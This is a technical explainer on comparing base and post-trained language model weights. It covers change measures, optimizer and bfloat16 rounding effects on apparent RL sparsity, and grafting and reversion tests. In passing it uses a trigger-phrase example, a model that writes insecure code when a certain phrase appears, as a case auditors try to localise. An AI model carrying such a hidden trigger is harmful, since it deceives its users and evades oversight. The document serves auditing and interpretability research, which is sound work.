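# Weight changes and causal importance in fine-tuned language models

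## How much a weight changed and how much the change matters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually make one in two stages. Pre-training fits the network to an enormous body of text and produces a base model. Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, works through a proof or declines certain requests. Post-training normally keeps the architecture and changes the parameters, or weights, which are the billions of stored numbers that determine what the network computes. The base model and its post-trained version therefore have the same set of parameters with different values, and anyone who has both models can subtract one's values from the other's.

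A post-trained model may do something the base model did not, such as flatter its users or write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) gave the name skill localization to the problem of finding the parameters responsible for such a change. They tried the obvious first approach on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, ranking its parameters by how far each had moved and looking at the top of the list. That list was long and only loosely connected to the task.

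### The parts of a transformer and how training moves them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream and described it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write one layer as two additions:

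$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$. The equations leave out a rescaling step called normalization. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the logits determine the tokens' probabilities.

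The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads in parallel. Each head has query and key matrices, which determine where it takes information from, and value and output matrices, which determine what it carries over. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. Each of those intermediate numbers is a neuron, and its parameters are one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. Many recent models add a third, gating matrix, so each of their neurons has three slices, one from each matrix.

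Each layer adds its output to a shared stream, so the effect of changing a weight in layer 5 depends on what layers 1 to 4 added to the stream and on how later layers use the sum.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are both kinds of post-training. In each, an optimizer repeatedly computes how a small change in each parameter would affect a training objective, then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. SFT uses prompts with fixed target answers and raises the probability of every token in those answers. RL uses answers that the model itself generates. In GRPO, a common RL method that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares with SFT, the model samples a group of answers to one prompt and a checker gives each a reward. Training then raises the probability of the answers that beat the group's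 average and lowers the probability of the rest. A third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

### One difference, two questions

Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the full list of base parameters and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ for the post-trained list. The weight difference is

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}},$$

entry by entry. When people add, scale or merge it as a unit they call it a task vector, the name that Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave it. They build new models of the form $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\Delta$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives back the post-trained model, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes the base model the opposite way.

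One can ask of any parameter, or any group of them, how far it moved. That is arithmetic on two files and needs no prompts. One can also ask what happens to the behavior if that move is undone. Answering this means running the model on chosen prompts and scoring the outputs, and the answer may differ for every behavior one cares to score. (Reversion does the undoing directly. Grafting goes the other way, copying post-trained values into the base model.)

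Ilharco and colleagues showed that two weight changes of the same size can affect a model's behavior differently. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Adding a random vector of the same magnitude instead left it at 4.8%.

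Released models also show, on a larger scale, that the size of a weight change reveals little about its effect unless the direction is known. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared training stages of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, with random weight changes of equal size. It measured their effects by KL divergence, which is how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stages moved the weights by about 15% of their norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and had about 5 times the effect of random changes. Reinforcement learning (RL) runs started from the base model moved the weights by only 0.06% to 0.15%, but had between 388 and 1,508 times the effect of random changes.

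### Change times sensitivity

Let $B$ be a behavior expressed as a number, for instance the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival, averaged over some prompts. The first-order estimate of what post-training did to $B$ is

$$B(\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta) - B(\theta_{\text{base}}) \;\approx\; \sum_i \Delta_i \, \frac{\partial B}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The derivative $\partial B/\partial\theta_i$, called the gradient or sensitivity, is how much the behavior changes per small unit of change in parameter $i$. Adding up only the terms that belong to one head or neuron gives an estimate of its effect.

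Two weights are enough to show what follows. Take an output $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with inputs $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$. Training raises $w_1$ by 0.02 and $w_2$ by 0.5. The sensitivity of $y$ to each weight is just the input that the weight multiplies, so the effects are

- $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$ for the first weight,
- $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for the second.

The first weight changed 25 times less than the second but had four times the effect. Squared change, a standard measure of size, makes the mismatch look worse because the second weight accounts for 99.8% of the squared change but only a fifth of the effect.

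If we swap the inputs so that $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 10$, the same two weight changes produce effects of 0.002 and 5. A parameter's sensitivity therefore depends on the prompts and the scoring method, and a ranking of parameters by importance is incomplete without specifying both.

In real networks, the gradient of the training loss varies widely from weight to weight. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) plotted this gradient against the size of each weight during fine-tuning on language and image tasks. The weights with large gradients were mostly small, except in the final classification layer.

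### What the formula leaves out

In the two-weight example the formula is exact, because $y$ is linear in the weights. A transformer is not linear in its weights, and the next terms of the expansion are

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta_i^2}\,\Delta_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{i<j}\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}\,\Delta_i\Delta_j .$$

The left-hand sum is the curvature, which describes how sensitivity to a parameter shifts as that parameter changes. The right-hand sum contains the interactions, where changing one parameter alters the sensitivity to another.

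Weights in successive layers interact roughly like factors in a product. Suppose $B = ab$ and training moves both $a$ and $b$ from 1 to 1.5, so $B$ rises by 1.25, from 1 to 2.25. Making either change alone in the base model raises $B$ by 0.5, for a total of 1 across the two changes. Undoing either change alone in the trained model lowers $B$ by 0.75, for a total of 1.5. Both procedures are sound, but neither total equals the actual gain of 1.25.

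When weight changes overlap in what they do, the measured effect of one set can also depend on which others are present. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to recognize patterns in financial charts, and accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%. When they undid the changes to the value and output matrices of the attention heads, accuracy did not change. When they kept only those changes and undid the rest, the model kept 81% of the gain. Changes elsewhere, mainly in the MLPs, could support the same predictions.

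Interactions are not always that strong. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) put the late layers of OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, on top of the base model's early layers. Even without the fine-tuned early layers, the late layers shifted the margin in favor of the learned answers by more than three logits. The paper recommends running this test with both the base and the fine-tuned early layers before calling a late change self-contained.

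KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two models agree, so its first-order term is zero at the base model and the leading term is quadratic. Cross terms can dominate this quadratic term. Shiromani randomized the sign of every entry in a weight difference but kept its size, which cancels the cross terms on average. The SFT differences had about 3 times the effect of their sign-scrambled versions. For the RL runs from the base model, the factor averaged about 600. Part of the increase comes from squaring. When a thousand small changes push a logit the same way, they add up before being squared, and the square of their sum is far larger than the sum of their squares.

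The evidence on how far to trust the first-order estimate is mixed. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 14 language tasks. The estimate often described fine-tuning well when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, which is close to what the model had learned in pre-training. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports encouragingly small first-order errors for the model as a whole, roughly 0.0007 to 0.018 on two simple tasks, for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

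Ranking individual components is harder. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama models that had learned to follow instructions. They copied the post-trained weights of one component at a time into the base model, measured the effect exactly, and compared the resulting ranking with the formula's. The two top-20 lists of heads overlapped by about two thirds. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80% in a 3-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 13-billion-parameter model. The exact neuron measurements on the larger model took about 20 days of computing, compared with 28 seconds for the formula, so people will keep using the formula. Sun and colleagues use it to pick candidates and then check them by swapping the actual weights, which seems the right way to combine the two methods.

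### What rides on the answer

People already use weight differences to edit and merge models and to save memory, and most of these uses depend on an assumption about which entries matter. Ilharco and colleagues edited GPT-2 by subtracting a task vector. They also summed eight task vectors to produce a single image classifier with 91.2% of the accuracy of eight specialized ones. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, treated small differences as expendable and let two versions of a model share the layers that differed little between them. This saved 18 to 48% of GPU memory, with a modest drop in benchmark scores for most of the models.

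Explaining the changes is harder, because a list of several billion small numbers has no obvious meaning. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in words how it has changed. Auditors have a related problem, because they often have a released model's weights but not its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, extracted the dominant directions of the weight difference from several commercial models and could tell from them that training had focused on subjects including mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

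Behind these uses stand three claims that are easy to run together.

An auditor who inspects only the parameters that changed most assumes that large changes are important. This assumption fails wherever someone can undo a large change without affecting the model's behavior.

Anyone who discards small weight changes to save memory assumes that they are unimportant. This does not follow from the claim that large changes are important. Every large change in a model might matter while a million tiny ones, each negligible alone, matter more in combination.

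Parameters that training left unchanged can still help explain a change in behavior. This is easy to overlook because they contribute nothing to $\Delta$. In the two-weight example, the small change of 0.02 had an effect because it was multiplied by an input of 10. In a transformer, earlier layers compute that input, possibly with weights that training never changed. Gupta and Gupta (2026) found a case of this kind in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They trained models to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what the model has memorized, and looked for the attention heads that the behavior depended on before and after training. At least seven of the top eight heads were the same.

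## Measuring how much each parameter changed

The usual ways of summarizing how much each layer's weights changed can rank the same layers in opposite orders. They also depend on things unrelated to behavior, such as the optimizer and the number format in which the developer saved the model. That number format explains much of a recent disagreement over whether reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model.

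### The usual measures

Take one weight matrix $W$ and its difference $\Delta W$. The squared change is the sum of the squared entries:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2 .$$

A layer's share of the change is its squared change divided by the whole model's. Squared changes add up across matrices, so the shares of all the layers sum to 100%.

Relative change compares the difference with the matrix as it was before training:

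$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_{\text{base}}\|_F}.$$

Shiromani reported that SFT changed Olmo 3's weights by about 15% and RL by about 0.1%, measured as relative change over the whole model. Late stretches of pre-training changed them by 37 to 38%.

A third measure ignores distance and counts how many entries differ at all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, call the unaltered share of the $n$ parameters the update sparsity:

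$$1 - \frac{\|\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}}\|_0}{n},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. In practice one also has to decide when two stored numbers count as equal, and that decision turns out to matter a good deal.

The last family of measures treats the difference as a matrix with a shape. The singular value decomposition writes it as

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

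Each term maps one direction in the matrix's input, $v_k$, to one direction in its output, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The squares of the singular values $\sigma_k$ sum to the squared change. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Rounding noise can make a tiny singular value nonzero, so researchers often report an effective rank, which gives small singular values little or no weight.

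The number of entries that changed in a matrix is easy to confuse with the rank of the change. Adding the same nonzero amount to every entry of a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix changes all 16 million entries, but the change has rank 1. If only the diagonal entries change, and all of them do, then just 4,000 entries are different but the change has full rank, which is 4,000.

The other measures can disagree just as sharply. Here are three invented matrices with plausible values:

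| | Matrix A | Matrix B | Matrix C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | 16 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Typical original weight | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entries altered | all | all | 1% |
| Size of each alteration | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| Squared change | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Share of squared change | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| Relative change | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5% |

Squared change ranks A first, then C, then B, and relative change reverses that order. Measured by the number of altered entries, C hardly changed, but those entries moved 15 to 30 times as far as any in A or B. Squared change is suited to dividing a total among layers, and relative change to comparing matrices of different scale. Neither measures how sensitive any behavior is to the changes, so neither can show which matrix an auditor should examine first.

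### Adam gives every parameter a similar step

Nearly all language-model training uses the optimizer Adam or its close variant AdamW. At each step Adam moves a weight by

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another a steady gradient of 0.000001. For each of them the top and bottom of the fraction are nearly equal, so both weights move by about $\eta$ per step. A thousandfold difference in sensitivity has dropped out.

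Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, proved that an Adam step cannot exceed $10\eta$ under PyTorch's default settings. Under settings common among developers of large models, the limit is about $1.4\eta$. To approach the $10\eta$ limit, they had to construct a sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a run of large ones, and even then the step peaked at $6.6\eta$.

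The final difference in a weight reflects how consistently its gradient kept the same sign. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight that moves in the same direction for 400 steps travels 0.0012. If the direction is random at each step, the weight typically ends up about 0.00006 from where it started, 20 times less. A large change under Adam is therefore a sign that the gradient consistently pushed the weight in one direction, but it is poor evidence that the loss was sensitive to that weight.

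Adam's even steps also distort comparisons between weights and between layers. Fine-tuning gradients tend to be largest on small weights, though the match is loose. In one experiment in *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, some of the top 0.001% of gradients were on weights outside the smallest 10%. Plain gradient descent, whose step is $\eta$ times the gradient, would move those small weights furthest. Adam moves them about as far as other weights, which is still a large relative change for a small weight. If every weight moves about equally far, a matrix with four times as many entries has about four times the squared change, whatever its role in the model. A ranking of layers by squared change may therefore be little more than a ranking by parameter count, and dividing by the number of entries is a sensible first correction.

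The optimizer also affects how many weights change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compared AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in RL on problems with checkable answers. AdamW changed about 10% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and SGD changed 0.01%. SGD's changes also had a much lower effective rank. Someone who compared the two counts without knowing the optimizers might well conclude that one model had learned much more than the other.

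### Different weights, same function

Some changes in weights have no effect on any output. An attention head computes

$$A\,X\,W_V W_O,$$

where $X$ holds the incoming vectors, $A$ says how much each position takes from each other position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices. Nothing nonlinear happens between the two matrices, so only their product affects the result. Multiply one by a number $c$ and divide the other by it:

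$$(c\,W_V)\left(\tfrac{1}{c}\,W_O\right) = W_V W_O .$$

Setting $c = 2$ doubles the value matrix and halves the output matrix. These are relative changes of 100% and 50%, but the model gives the same answers as before to every prompt.

Rotations work in the same way. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, proved that one can rotate the value matrix and apply the matching rotation to the output matrix without changing what the attention layer computes. One can also reorder the heads. (The two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter, an add-on that developers train in place of the full weights, have the same freedom, so their separate sizes are not unique either.)

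Training is unlikely to produce a large change of this kind by itself. The loss is flat along such a direction, so the gradient does not point that way, though weight decay and Adam's uneven rescaling of the gradient can cause some drift. The greater risk is that someone rewrites the weights after training, for instance to make the model easier to compress, and an auditor then subtracts the base model's weights from the rewritten ones.

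Even when nobody rescales the weights, the measured change depends on how the base model happens to divide scale between $W_V$ and $W_O$. Suppose a head has only two numbers, $v$ and $o$, and its output is their product. If both are 1, raising $v$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. If the base model instead has $v = 2$ and $o = 0.5$, the output is the same, but $v$ has to rise by 0.2 for the same gain, so the squared change is four times as large. Change times sensitivity is the same in both cases, because the sensitivity to $v$ is half as large in the second. Relative change is 10% in both, which is an advantage of that measure. Comparing the product $W_V W_O$ before and after training also removes the ambiguity.

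### Changes too small to store

Developers usually release large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the spacing is $2^{e-7}$ for a weight between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ in size. Rounding erases a change to a stored weight if the change is smaller than half the spacing, $2^{e-8}$, which is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size.

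Consider an RL step of 0.000003, a typical size:

- A weight near 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, where the spacing is about 0.000122. Half of that is 0.000061, so the step is about 20 times too small and the stored value stays put.
- A weight near 0.0005 lies between $2^{-11}$ and $2^{-10}$, where the spacing is about 0.0000038. Half of that is 0.0000019. The step is big enough, and the stored value moves to its neighbor.

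The optimizer applied the same update to both weights, but only the smaller one changed. Most weights are like the larger one. Miahi and Belilovsky examined five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found median weights of 0.010 to 0.018. At this learning rate, about 95 to 98% of the weights were too large for a single ordinary step to change them.

Standard mixed-precision training avoids losing these small steps by keeping a second copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. The optimizer applies every step to these master weights, and the software rounds them to bfloat16 each time it runs the model. For the weight near 0.02, the first 20 steps in one direction change only the master weight. The 21st moves it past the midpoint between two bfloat16 values, and the rounded weight jumps by 0.000122, or about 41 steps' worth.

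Some training code keeps no master copy, so each step starts from the rounded value and the weight near 0.02 never moves, no matter how many steps push it in the same direction. Shiromani trained a half-billion-parameter model this way and found that 99% of the weights did not change at a learning rate of 0.0000005, and 36 to 46% did not change at a rate 100 times higher. Adding a float32 master copy to the same recipe moved the model 1.5 to 14 times further at the two lower learning rates in that comparison.

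The number of bfloat16 weights that changed is therefore roughly the number that moved by more than 0.2 to 0.4% of their own value. This threshold explains much of the difference between training methods. In Olmo 3, SFT moved the weights by far more than this threshold, and RL moved them by less. Even if both methods had changed every weight, we would expect nearly all the stored weights to differ after SFT and many to look unchanged after RL.

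### Does RL leave most weights alone?

Mukherjee and colleagues popularized counting how many weights change. They compared public models before and after training with seven methods they count as RL, including DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. The share was 86% even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after more than 8,000 RL steps. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. The changed weights did not cluster in particular layers, and in the four models they checked, the average rank of the weight differences was above 99% of the maximum.

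They then tested whether training only the weights that had changed was enough to reproduce the result. After an ordinary training run, they noted which weights had changed, went back to the starting model and repeated the run with all other weights frozen. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. The second model matched the first in 94.0% of its weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Its average test scores were slightly higher with both DPO (41.9 against 40.3) and PRIME (72.2 against 69.8).

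The proposed explanation is that RL trains a model on text close to what it would write anyway, so little has to change. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own changed more than 90% of them. Penalties that keep a model near its starting point made almost no difference. With such a penalty, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without it.

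All these counts treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues objected that no fixed tolerance suits a format like bfloat16, in which the gap between adjacent values grows with the size of the number. The rule treats weights of 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although one is twice the other and they are about 134 bfloat16 steps apart. When Mukherjee and colleagues used a far stricter tolerance in an appendix, the unchanged share fell from 96% to 72% in one model and from 81% to 52% in another, but hardly moved in a third.

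Zhu and colleagues instead called two weights equal if they differed by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Neighboring bfloat16 values are always further apart than that, so the rule is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. The lowest RL figures came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, two versions of which had been trained for unusually long. The results therefore differ from the earlier counts because of the choice of models as well as the better test.

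They also compared where the visible changes fell in five RL runs that started from that small model but used different data and algorithms. The runs altered overlapping sets of weights. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights altered in both by the number altered in at least one. In one layer, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The altered weights formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

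### Three gates and a rotation

To explain the pattern, Zhu and colleagues proposed the Three-Gate Theory. RL reweights answers that the model already gives, so each step can change the model's output probabilities only slightly. The structure of the pre-trained matrices then directs the update away from their principal directions, the ones with the largest singular values, and toward directions that affect the outputs less. Finally, bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest weight changes, so the update looks sparse.

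Part of their evidence compares the singular values of each matrix before and after training:

$$\frac{\|\sigma(W_{\text{post}})-\sigma(W_{\text{base}})\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_{\text{base}})\|_2}.$$

This number was tiny after RL and much larger after SFT. The leading singular directions also rotated less under RL. I would expect both results from the size of the weight changes alone. The theorem that Zhu and colleagues cite bounds the rotation by the largest singular value of $\Delta W$ divided by the gap between neighboring singular values of $W_{\text{base}}$, and it holds for a small change in any direction. A fair test of direction would first scale the SFT and RL weight differences to the same size.

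A second piece of evidence concerns individual weights. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix using only its leading singular directions and called the largest entries of the result its principal weights. RL visibly changed fewer principal weights than expected by chance, and more of the small weights. The shortfall in principal weights grew when they excluded those that were small in the original matrix. We would expect this from rounding, because the remaining principal weights are large, and larger weights need larger changes for the difference to be visible after rounding.

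In the more ambitious rotation test, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base and also reordered the heads in one of them. These changes left the function the model computed unchanged. They then trained the model with RL and compared the positions of the weights that training changed with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two modified layers and stayed high in all the others.

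The function had not changed, so this is good evidence that the pattern depends on the particular numbers in the matrices. It does not show that the principal directions are the cause, because rounding alone would also scramble the pattern. Rotating a matrix gives every position a new weight and therefore a new rounding threshold.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on counting altered weights. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with parts of it frozen. After 320 steps, training only the principal half of the weights gave an average score of 53.8 on four mathematics tests, compared with 55.4 for training only the other half and 57.4 for training everything. The order was the same after 500 steps. The gap of about 1.5 points between the two halves favors their theory, but rounding could also explain it, because principal weights tend to be large and rounding delays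 visible changes in large weights. Repeating the comparison in float32 would separate the two explanations.

### The same training in float32

In *RL's Razor*, a study mainly of how models forget old skills, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the rounding explanation directly by repeating their training in float32 instead of bfloat16. Performance was identical, but the sparsity disappeared. The weight differences had full rank under every training method they tried, including SFT.

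Zhu and colleagues found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which made more updates large enough to survive rounding. They still argued that precision could not fully explain the sparsity, because their training software already kept its optimizer state in float32.

Work on rounding in 2026 explains how both observations can be true. A float32 master copy does not prevent the bfloat16 copy from looking sparse. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the share of weights that changed at each update while they trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO:

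| Number format | Weights that changed per update |
|---|---|
| float32 (master copy) | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, ten of them for digits) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, seven of them for digits) | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

All four rows describe the same training. Models with 8 to 671 billion parameters showed the same pattern in bfloat16, where each update left at least 98% of weights unchanged. Almost every matrix still had some changed entries.

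Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same at each step, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, so most of the unchanged weights did receive a training signal. They predicted from the sizes of the weights alone that 95 to 98% would stay the same, so rounding accounts for most of the effect. The share of unchanged weights is lower in finished models than in a single step because the master weights keep drifting over a whole run and more of them cross a rounding boundary.

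Shiromani twice repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using the published recipe and float32 master weights. After rounding to bfloat16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights in the two reruns were identical to those of the starting model, compared with 47.9% in the released version.

### How much of each claim survives

The counts by Mukherjee and colleagues accurately describe the stored files if the files are compared bit for bit instead of with a fixed tolerance. The contrast between RL and SFT also holds for stored files, and Zhu and colleagues found it again in other models. The claim that RL leaves most weights untouched does not hold up. Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation, that the training text resembles the model's own, may still help explain why RL makes such small changes, although the public models they compared also differed in learning rate and other settings.

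The finding that the difference has nearly full rank is correct but not very informative, because altered entries scattered across a matrix almost always give full rank, and so does rounding noise. The finding rules out an exactly low-rank difference, but a few directions could still account for most of the squared change. Checking this requires the sizes of the singular values.

In the retraining experiment, the frozen weights match by construction. If about 81% of the weights were frozen in the DPO run, as the count for the released DPO model suggests, then 94% agreement overall means that roughly two thirds of the trained weights matched. Mukherjee and colleagues also report 100% agreement at a looser tolerance of 0.0001. But the DPO stage that Shiromani reran moved the weights by only 0.085% of their norm, or about 0.00002 for a weight of 0.02, so at that tolerance a model could look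 almost identical before and after DPO. Training only the visibly altered weights still matched the scores of full training in these two cases.

Zhu and colleagues' finding that the same positions change across runs looks solid. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that two DPO runs differing only in their random seed shared about 60% of their altered weights, against 37% expected by chance. The proposed cause, that training steers updates away from principal directions, is less certain. Small weights cross the rounding threshold first in every run, which alone would make the positions recur. The steering may well happen too, but most of the tests so far would have given the same results without it.

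The float32 result of Shenfeld and colleagues has the strongest support, because Hu and colleagues found the same contrast within a single training run. It shows that good performance does not require the sparsity, but not that the hidden changes can be safely ignored.

Gao and Gao (2026) show in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that very small weight changes can have a large combined effect. They took one optimizer step at a learning rate of 0.000001 and tested the model on 64 logic puzzles. In float32, accuracy rose from 17% to 84%. With rounding to bfloat16, accuracy was still 19% after three steps. Each weight in the float32 run had moved by only about a millionth, but the moves were coordinated, so their effects added up.

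The two copies can differ for a long time. In RL, the bfloat16 copy usually generates the answers used to train the model, and Gao and Gao found that it lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the float32 master. In some runs, the saved master scored 12 to 50 points lower than its rounded copy. A float32 checkpoint may therefore behave differently from the model in use, so an auditor who receives one should measure the weight difference on the copy that people run.

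## Testing which changes produce a behavior

Researchers can find which weight changes a behavior depends on by building hybrid models that have only some of the changes and running them on the same prompts. Measuring the weight difference does not reveal this.

### Grafting and reversion

Let $m$ be a mask, a list with one entry for every parameter: 1 if the parameter belongs to the group under test and 0 if it does not. Grafting copies the group's post-trained values into the base model:

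$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = m\odot\theta_{\text{post}} + (1-m)\odot\theta_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Reversion starts from the other end and resets the group to its base values:

$$\theta_{\text{revert}} = \theta_{\text{post}} - m\odot\Delta .$$

The mask may cover a layer, an attention head, a neuron or any scattered set of weights. Panigrahi and colleagues, who formulated grafting this way, chose the mask by optimization.

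A full test has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts and a score $B$, and score both original models. The gap between them is $G = B(\theta_{\text{post}}) - B(\theta_{\text{base}})$.
2. Fix the mask before looking at any results.
3. Score the grafted model. The recovery is the share of the gap that the graft closes, $\big(B(\theta_{\text{graft}}) - B(\theta_{\text{base}})\big)/G$.
4. Score the reverted model. The cost is the share of the gap that reversion reopens, $\big(B(\theta_{\text{post}}) - B(\theta_{\text{revert}})\big)/G$.

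If adding only the group's changes to the base model recovers nearly 100% of the behavior, those changes are sufficient to produce it in that model. If undoing only those changes in the post-trained model removes nearly 100% of the behavior, they are necessary for it in that model. Both conclusions hold only for the chosen prompts and score. Neither shows that the group contains the whole skill, because the base model's own weights contribute much of the computation in every hybrid.

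Reverting a group of weight changes gives the same model as grafting all the other changes onto the base model. If reverting all the attention changes leaves the behavior intact, the other changes are sufficient to produce it, but this does not show that the attention changes are useless.

Resetting a weight to its base value is different from deleting it. Liao and colleagues deleted 56 directions from the attention heads of their chart-reading CLIP model, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Reverting all the fine-tuning changes to the heads' value and output matrices had not reduced accuracy. The deletion also removed the pre-trained weights along those directions, which were on average 28 times as large as the change from fine-tuning.

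### Why one test can mislead

Suppose post-training changes two components, A and B, and the behavior score rises from 0 to 100. In one model, either change is enough, perhaps because A and B are neurons that can each make the same word the most likely output. In another model, both changes are needed, perhaps because A detects a trigger phrase and B makes the model write insecure code in response to A's signal.

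| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A only | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Score with B only | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Score with both changes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Recovery from grafting A** | **100%** | **0%** | **50%** |
| **Cost of reverting A** | **0%** | **100%** | **50%** |

An auditor would wrongly rule out both A and B by only reverting components one at a time in the first model, or by only grafting them one at a time in the second. Running both tests reveals the error, because the recovery from grafting a component equals the loss from reverting it when the components' effects add up, and differs when they do not.

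*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same two cases for activation patching, which copies internal signals between runs of a model without changing its weights. The paper compares the cases to OR and AND gates in a circuit. In practice, redundancy is often partial. When researchers disable an attention head, others may act as backups, and in one study the paper cites, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss.

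Testing groups of components helps, but nobody can test every group. A thousand components already form 499,500 pairs.

### Reversion and retention in CLIP

Liao and colleagues ran both tests on five fine-tuned CLIP models, changing only the last six blocks of the image encoder. They call the grafting test retention because they keep one group of changes and revert the rest. The table gives recovery and loss for the attention value and output matrices (VO) and for the MLPs, with accuracy losses converted into shares of the total gain.

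| Task | Accuracy before and after | Recovery, VO only | Cost of reverting VO | Recovery, MLP only | Cost of reverting MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 81% | 0% | 99% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 47.0% → 97.7% | 87% | 2% | 96% | 5% |
| Flowers | 78.7% → 99.0% | 55% | 7% | 86% | 24% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% → 97.4% | 44% | 11% | 81% | 45% |
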